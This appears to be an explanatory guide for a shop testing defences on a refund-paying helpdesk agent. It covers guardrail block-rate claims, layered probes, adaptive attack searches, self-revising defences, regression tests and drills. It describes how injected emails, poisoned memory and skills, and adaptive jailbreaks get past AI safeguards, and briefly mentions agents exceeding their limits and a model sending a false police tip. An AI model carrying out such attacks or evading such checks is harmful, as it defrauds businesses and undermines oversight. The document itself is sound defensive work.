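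Anthropic claims in the Opus 5 card that the two layers of auto mode "fail independently". Probes flag suspicious text coming in, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls going out. An attack has to get past both. In the browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.08% with auto mode. The layers act at different points, but their failures could still be correlated. An injection that reads like a normal part of the user's task may not trigger the probes, and the tool call it leads to may look harmless enough to pass the classifier. Checking the claim would require results for each layer alone, but the card reports only the two combined. It also doesn't make clear whether the attackers could revise their text against auto mode or only against the model.

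The card has some evidence that layers don't cut attack success by a fixed proportion. The table shows how the probes performed with different underlying models, all using extended thinking.

| Model | Test | Attempts that succeeded without probes | With probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 0.56% | 0.18% | 68% |
| Mythos 5 | Coding | 0.45% | 0.41% | 9% |
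| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 28% |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 0.54% | 0.25% | 54% |

In coding, the probes removed about 70% of the successful attacks against Opus 4.8 but hardly any against Mythos 5. This may be because the few attacks that can fool Mythos 5 are also the ones that look least like attacks. The counts for Mythos 5 are small (about 36 successes without probes and 33 with them), so chance could explain some of the difference. Still, a vendor who measured the 70% reduction on Opus 4.8 and applied it to another model's results could have been badly wrong.

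Anthropic's earlier safeguards for its browser extension also helped some models more than others. They cut attack success from 13.8% to 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 8.0% to 7.6% for Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 to 1.4%. Anthropic tested each configuration with 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

The shop can measure the overlap directly by collecting the attacks that beat the guardrail, sending the resulting refund requests to the gate, and counting how many go through. It then needs to run an adaptive search against both controls together.

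### A claim to block 95% of attacks

A vendor tells the shop that its guardrail blocks 95% of attacks. If that figure comes from a test of 100 attacks, its 95% confidence interval is 89% to 98%. The larger uncertainty is how well the guardrail works when a blocked attacker tries again.

If every email has a one-in-twenty chance of getting through, an attacker has better than even odds of success by the fourteenth email. If the 5% that get through all use one style of attack that always works, most attackers will never succeed, but anyone who knows the style will succeed on the first try. The reported block rate is 95% in both cases. A fixed test set can't show how hard the successful style is to discover.

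The 95% may also include attacks that would have failed anyway. Suppose the agent ignores 90 of 100 test attacks without a guardrail. A guardrail that catches those 90 and five of the other ten has blocked 95%, but has only halved the number that succeed, from ten to five. The shop should ask how many attacks succeed without the guardrail and how many of those the guardrail blocks.

Some vendors instead quote a summary score such as AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text. Narisetty and colleagues cite a detector, Attention Tracker, that had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on another. A trivial adaptive attack got past it every time.

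Simon Willison calls 99% filtering a failing grade, and *AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (nate, 2026) notes that he has the same objection to vendors who promise 95%. A database filter that let through one malicious query in twenty would leave the application open to anyone willing to send twenty. nate agrees with Willison and calls such a product a delay. He writes for Zuplo, which sells access controls as the alternative and says they have no success rate to quote. The Cowork case shows why Zuplo's claim goes too far, since a fixed rule can also permit a harmful action, and a tester can count how often it does.

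nate still advises buying the filter, because it lowers the number of attacks that reach the controls behind it. How much that is worth depends on who is attacking. Say a thousand strangers each send the shop one copied attack, and 2% would work without a guardrail. That is 20 thefts. A guardrail that stops 95% of the working ones leaves one. Against a single determined thief with unlimited emails, the same guardrail might change nothing except the date.

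The guardrail can also raise the thief's costs. At one chance in twenty, a success takes 20 attempts on average. If an attempt costs a fraction of a cent, the extra attempts add almost nothing. But if each email has to quote a genuine order number, and the cheapest order costs $10, the average success costs $200 in orders, more than the $80 refund it steals. The 19 failures also give staff a chance to spot the thief, if someone reviews what the guardrail blocked. Willison is right that a 95% block rate doesn't justify letting an agent pay refunds on its own, but a shop with a sound gate may still find the guardrail worth its price.

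### Questions for a vendor

- What counts as an attack in your figure, and what counts as blocking it? An alert that arrives after the refund has gone shouldn't count.
- How many of those attacks succeed when the guardrail is off?
- How many scenarios did you test, how many attempts did the attacker make in each, and how many scenarios did you lose? Ask for the counts, because a percentage hides the sample size.
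- Did the attackers see your product's responses and revise their attacks? If a program did the attacking, which other products has it beaten?
- What share of genuine traffic did you block *at the same threshold*, and whose traffic was it?
- At our volume, how many alerts a day should we expect, and how many will be real?
- Which attacks got through? A vendor who has studied its failures can describe them by type. One who can't has probably not looked.
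- If you sell several layers, what does each catch alone, and how many of the attacks that beat the first does the second stop?
- Who ran the test, who paid for it, and may we run our own and publish the result?

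## Keeping the evidence current

A test result applies to the system the shop tested and the attacks its testers could devise at the time, and both change. The supplier replaces the model with a new version, a developer edits the system prompt to make the agent friendlier, or someone gives the agent a tool for issuing store credit. The guardrail's vendor updates the filter on its own servers, which changes how the guardrail behaves without anyone at the shop touching it. Attackers also share methods that nobody knew about during the test.

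Some of these changes make the agent safer, but you can't tell which from the old result. The effect can be large even when the control stays the same. Anthropic's probes stopped most of the otherwise successful coding attacks on one of its models and hardly any on another. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a draft outline from the US standards agency, warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter the behaviour of predictive AI (systems that forecast or score things).

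A published test set can also lose its value even if the agent stays the same, because a vendor may train the next version of its guardrail on those tests.

### Vassilev's proof

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, May 2026), Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, gives a more general reason to keep testing. He argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. He starts from the incompleteness theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

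In Vassilev's 2025 preprint, an organisation has a policy that determines which prompts to block, and a checker accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. Prompts can be of any length. The argument has four steps:

1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts. If one of them were the longest, an attacker could add a harmless sentence to it, and the policy would have to block the longer version too.
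2. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many computer programs are n bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many blocked prompts, it is true that no program of n bits or fewer prints them.
3. Suppose the checker could accept a proof of that statement for some prompt. A programmer could then write a search program that tries every blocked prompt with every proof, shortest first, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
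4. The search program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log<sub>2</sub> n bits to write down (20 bits for a million). If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from the four steps. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a guardrail can block an email without proving any such statement. Every prompt in the proof is one that the policy already blocks. The proof also doesn't rule out a guardrail that accepts only ten fixed questions, which is a finite set of rules that no clever wording can get past. Vassilev's second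 theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, but it relies on the same kind of statement and has the same gap.

His informal argument is more convincing. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a cryptographer or a thief, and the wording may not show which. A guardrail that has to accept ordinary language will misclassify some requests, and attackers can search for those. Given how many published defences researchers have broken, a tester should assume that a bypass exists. That assumption is a judgement from experience, although NIST's press release presents it as a mathematical certainty.

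Even if the proof had no gaps, the shop still wouldn't know how much work it takes to find a bypass. Every account with a password has an input that opens it, but people still rely on passwords because guessing a good one takes too long. Vassilev points out that his proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding a bypass. The adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues are more useful here because the researchers recorded how many queries the successful attacks took.

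### Does the limit apply to action controls?

Vassilev's definition of guardrails includes approval workflows and policy engines, which are action controls. His argument about ambiguous language applies to an employee who approves refunds, since a well-written email can deceive a person. It doesn't apply to a gate that compares an account number with the one on the order, because that check doesn't involve interpreting the email.

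A stricter result covers controls that judge a computer program before it runs, as a coding agent's gate might. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must decide from the code alone whether a program will ever perform a forbidden action. The gatekeeper can eventually catch every unsafe program by running it and watching, but no method can clear every safe one. For example, a program might look for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. Mathematicians believe no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, and certifying the program as safe would require that proof.

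A time limit makes the problem solvable. If a program may run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can run it in a sandbox for an hour. But no check that is always right can be much faster than this for every program, because an attacker can write a program that runs the check on itself and then does the opposite of what the check predicts.

Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it, at eight different time limits. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right every time, and the other seven never were. Random programs were much easier to judge. About 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps or more missed none of them. A tester who used only random programs would have concluded that a short check was enough, which is the mistake people make with static tests of guardrails.

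The theorem doesn't apply to several kinds of action control. A sandbox or monitor that blocks the forbidden operation when the program attempts it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. A gate can also accept only a short list of simple, recognisable programs and refuse the rest, including some safe ones. The shop's refund gate is simpler because it only compares a few fields in a single request. No theorem stops such a gate from enforcing its rules perfectly. But Pérez-Acle's forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm, so the shop still has to find out whether its rules forbid the right things and cover every route.

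### The cost of finding a bypass

Vassilev uses his proof to argue for a programme of continuous monitoring and updating, which NIST endorses. Testers constantly try to find new attacks before criminals do, developers update the guardrails against each one, and the organisation prepares to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He told NIST that the aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. This advice doesn't depend on the proof, since it would be sensible even if a perfect guardrail were possible but nobody had built one.

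Some evidence suggests that safeguards can come to take longer to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI's experts tested each model's safeguards against biological misuse by looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful requests. Finding one took about 40 times as long with the later model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

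The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an improvement "between model generations", but a comparison of two models can't establish a general trend. Effort also varied by type of harm. Davies says one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes the gains to investment in safeguards, not to more capable models. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks.

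Developers have far more reason to invest in preventing biological misuse than refund fraud, so the shop can't assume that a newer model will be harder to attack. AISI also tested jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, and it counted the hours human experts spent. Attack programs improve when a stronger model runs them, as Kurakin and colleagues found. Attacks can therefore become faster or cheaper even if the shop changes nothing, and the shop can detect this only by repeating its tests with current attack programs and recording how much time and money the attacks take.

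### When to test again

NIST's outline recommends running a new vulnerability scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that Nancy Wang, the chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, would go further and have model updates, prompt changes and agent reconfigurations automatically trigger a set of attacks. Running these attacks works well as a first check, but a fixed set is still a static test.

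The full test of the shop's claim takes tens of thousands of emails, so the shop can't repeat it after every small edit, but it can match the test to the change.

| Event | What to run before relying on the control again |
|---|---|
| Small edit to the system prompt | Past attacks and a sample of ordinary tasks |
| New model version | Past attacks, ordinary tasks and a new adaptive search with all controls on |
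| New guardrail version or threshold | The same, plus a week of recorded genuine email to measure false alarms |
| New tool, permission or gate rule | Handwritten forbidden calls through every route, then a search for harm within the permitted calls |
| New attack method, or a theft by a route the claim covers | An adaptive search that starts from the new method |
| Three months without any of these | A fresh hidden set of attacks and a new adaptive search |

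Silent updates are the hardest of these events to notice. The shop can send the guardrail the same 50 test emails every morning and compare the scores. Several of the emails should score close to the blocking threshold, where a small change in the filter is most likely to change the verdict. Some guardrails give slightly different scores each time, so the shop needs two weeks of normal results before it can recognise an unusual one. Any unexplained shift counts as a new version. The shop can also ask the vendor to agree in the contract not to change the version, or at least to give notice of updates.

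### Past failures and fresh attacks

The past attacks form a regression suite, a set of tests that check whether old faults have come back. The shop adds every attack that succeeded in its own tests or in real life, along with published cases that could happen to a similar agent. For each attack, it stores the email, the configuration at the time and the harm to look for, such as money reaching the wrong account. It runs each attack several times because the response can vary. It also runs the suite in a test system with the gate turned off, so that the gate can't hide a failing guardrail.

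A failure in this suite shows that a known attack works again, but a pass is much less informative. If an attack email got past the guardrail last month and the vendor trained the guardrail to block it, the guardrail may have learned to recognise the trick, or only that email's wording. Sending the same email again can't show which it learned.

The shop therefore also needs a new hidden set of attacks, written by people who haven't seen the repairs. If the guardrail catches 98% of the old attacks and 60% of the new ones, the repairs were probably too narrow, though the new attacks might also be harder. Testing an earlier version of the guardrail on the same new set helps tell the two explanations apart.

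A hidden set is good for only one round of repairs. Once the vendor has seen the attacks that got through, those attacks belong in the regression suite, and the testers have to write new ones. If the guardrail runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor also receives every test email and could keep copies and train on them. The shop can forbid this by contract, but it is safest to assume that any attack it has sent is no longer secret. Even a fresh hidden set is a static test, so the shop still needs the adaptive search.

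### Defences that revise themselves

Repairing a defence by hand after each failure is slow, and some researchers have tried to automate the work. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HARD, a system with two parts that it can rewrite: a written security policy that the agent's model reads, and a set of rules that can block the agent's actions. After each round of attacks, a language model examines the runs that went wrong, decides which part was responsible, and rewrites that part, changing as little as possible.

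The researchers tested the revised defences on attacks that HARD hadn't used to revise them. The table gives the share of attack scenarios in which the attacker succeeded. In each row, the best handwritten defence is whichever of three existing products did best.

| Type of attack | No added defence | Best handwritten defence | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | 66.3% | 36.1% | 12.1% |
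| Instructions in outside content | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 63.9% | 36.5% | 13.9% |
| Poisoned skill | 60.5% | 39.5% | 7.4% |
| User's request, revised after each result (adaptive) | 36.1% | 30.1% | 26.5% |
| Harmful task spread over several requests (adaptive) | 30.9% | 24.1% | 12.1% |

These figures come from the paper's main table. The paper's text gives somewhat different rates for HARD in the first four rows, from 1.0% to 15.4%.

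HARD cut the success of the static attacks by 78–94%, but it cut the success of the attack that revised a user's request by only about a quarter. Even that figure may overstate HARD's protection, because the adaptive attacks did worse than most of the static ones against the undefended agent, which suggests that the attacker was weak or the scenarios were harder. Neither adaptive attack used outside content such as emails, the channel that matters most to the shop.

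On their own, the action rules lowered the attack success rate against the revised requests only from 36.1% to 32.5%. This doesn't contradict the case for fixed rules on refunds. Ruan and colleagues think the rules HARD generated caught surface patterns in attacks. The shop's rule instead limits where money can go, whatever the attack looks like.

Self-revision can also reduce the useful work an agent completes, and a test without attacks would miss this. When the researchers used GPT-5.5 to write the revisions, attacks through poisoned memory succeeded 20.3% of the time, down from 63.9%. The agent still completed about 95% of ordinary tasks without an attack, but under attack it completed only 7.2% of users' tasks, down from 57.8%. When another model wrote the revisions, the share completed under attack rose to 85.9%. A tester should therefore check whether a genuine customer still gets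 a refund when the email thread contains an attack.

HARD's results also need an independent judge, because the same language model identified failed runs during the revisions and successful attacks in the final test. If that model misses some kind of harm, HARD isn't revised to prevent it, and the final test doesn't count it.

A self-revising defence would create two further problems for the shop. Each revision would be a new configuration that needs new tests. And if the system learned from real attacks, attackers' text would reach the model that rewrites the rules. Letting a model draft Progent's rules from customers' emails carries the same risk. An attacker could send emails designed to make the system block genuine customers. The shop could let the system propose changes in a test copy and have a person approve any that loosen a rule.

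### Drills and response times

Since some attacks will succeed, the shop also needs to know how quickly its staff would notice one. In a drill, a tester sends the live agent an attack email about one of the shop's own orders, with the same protection against real losses as the decoy refunds. Only one manager knows about the drill in advance. A person should choose the drill emails, and the shop should keep its automated search in a test copy, where an unexpected success can't touch real money.

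It can also plant canaries, which are fake records or access keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, and set an alarm that goes off if anyone opens or uses them. In voluntary guidance published in October 2026, three US agencies recommend canaries for detecting agents that have exceeded their limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) The agencies also advise operators to confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart an agent after an incident.

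For each drill or real attack, the shop records when the email arrived, when someone noticed, when staff stopped further losses, and when a repair passed its tests. It also records how long it takes to add each newly published attack method to its test suite. These times are easy to confuse. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says that in incidents at three AI companies, it took 72 days for anyone to detect a false tip that a model had sent to the police, 84 days for OpenAI to notify Australia of a breach, and about four months for Google to confirm one. Each figure measures something different, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

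Stopping the losses often matters more than repairing the fault. Suppose a thief finds a way to get one $80 refund an hour past a shop's reviewers, and staff notice after six hours. If they immediately suspend refunds to new accounts, the shop loses $480. If they keep allowing those refunds for the three days it takes to write and test a repair, the loss grows to $6,240.

The records have to come from a place the agent can't change. The TechRadar piece recommends using logs from the system the agent acted on and treating the agent's own account as a claim to check. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST likewise wants records of an agent's actions to reveal any tampering. For the shop, the best source is the payment company's log of refunds.

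### What outside bodies ask for

Auditors and business customers may want evidence in a recognised form. NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI through a series of overlays, which select controls for a particular use and explain how to apply them. The January 2026 outline covers only predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. It notes that attackers can use a system's responses to refine their attacks. Yet its suggested quality measure is "resilience against known attack types", which a static test could satisfy. It lists penetration testing, in which people try to break in, only as a possible addition.

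NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by June 2026 and to finish the series, including a volume on agents, in 2027. When NIST last updated its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026, the page listed no overlay draft newer than the January outline. The shop therefore has no NIST overlay to follow for its helpdesk agent yet. The overlays are also optional, and NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

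The October guidance comes closer to calling for adaptive tests. It recommends that people and AI systems attack both the controls and the monitors, and that independent auditors assess them. But its main audience is organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as an action that no operator or attacker instructed. A theft caused by a malicious email would not count, so the shop should keep its own count of such thefts.

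OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks to language model applications, according to Help Net Security. The shop can use the ranking to decide what to worry about, but it isn't a test. A vendor may also cite an OWASP testing guide, a certificate under the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, or compliance with Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. The shop should ask for the test report behind any such claim. The report should cover the questions the shop would put to any vendor, and include which version the testers attacked and when. If the vendor can produce only policies and lists of controls, the shop has evidence of a process but not of what happens when someone tries to get past the controls.

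### An evidence record for the helpdesk agent

The shop can keep its own evidence on one page, with links to the full logs. The record below uses invented results. The shop chose 93 scenarios in advance because that number supports its claim even if the attacker succeeds in one.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Claim | An outsider who controls an email, knows the security controls and has 500 attempts per scenario can misdirect a refund in fewer than 5% of scenarios. The controls block at most 0.5% of genuine emails. |
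| Configuration | Named versions of the model, system prompt, guardrail and gate; the guardrail's threshold; the full list of tools and permissions; the instructions that staff follow when they approve refunds |
| Testers and dates | Three outside testers and a current attack program, 9–27 November 2026; 210 hours of work and $6,400 in computing costs |
| Adaptive test | Scenarios lost, of 93: 61 with no controls, 38 with the guardrail alone, 3 with the gate and staff approval alone, 1 with everything on (95% upper bound just under 5%) |
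| False alarms | 55 of 14,000 genuine emails in one week (0.39%) |
| Past attacks | All 46 failed in each of five runs |
| Live drills | Staff noticed 5 of 6; median time to notice 3 hours, and to suspend refunds 20 minutes more |
| Known gaps | Nobody tested instructions in delivery notes. Reviewers knew that a test was taking place that month. One reviewer approved a refund to an account whose name resembled the customer's. |
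| Not covered | Refunds to the right card that the customer isn't owed; disclosure of customers' addresses |
| Events that void the record | Any change to the configuration; an unexplained shift in the guardrail's daily scores; a theft by a route that the claim covers; a new attack method that works in a trial; 27 February 2027 |
| Owner | The head of payments, who didn't build the agent and can suspend refunds to new accounts |

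The known gaps belong on the same page as the results, because a manager who reads only the 1 in 93 figure might connect the agent to a new source of customer text without realising that nobody has tested the delivery notes. The shop also plans to show the account holder's name next to the customer's on the approval screen. That should make the reviewer's mistake less likely, but it changes the configuration, so the record will lapse when the new screen goes live. Until the new tests are complete, the shop can hold every refund to a new account until a second member of staff has checked it.
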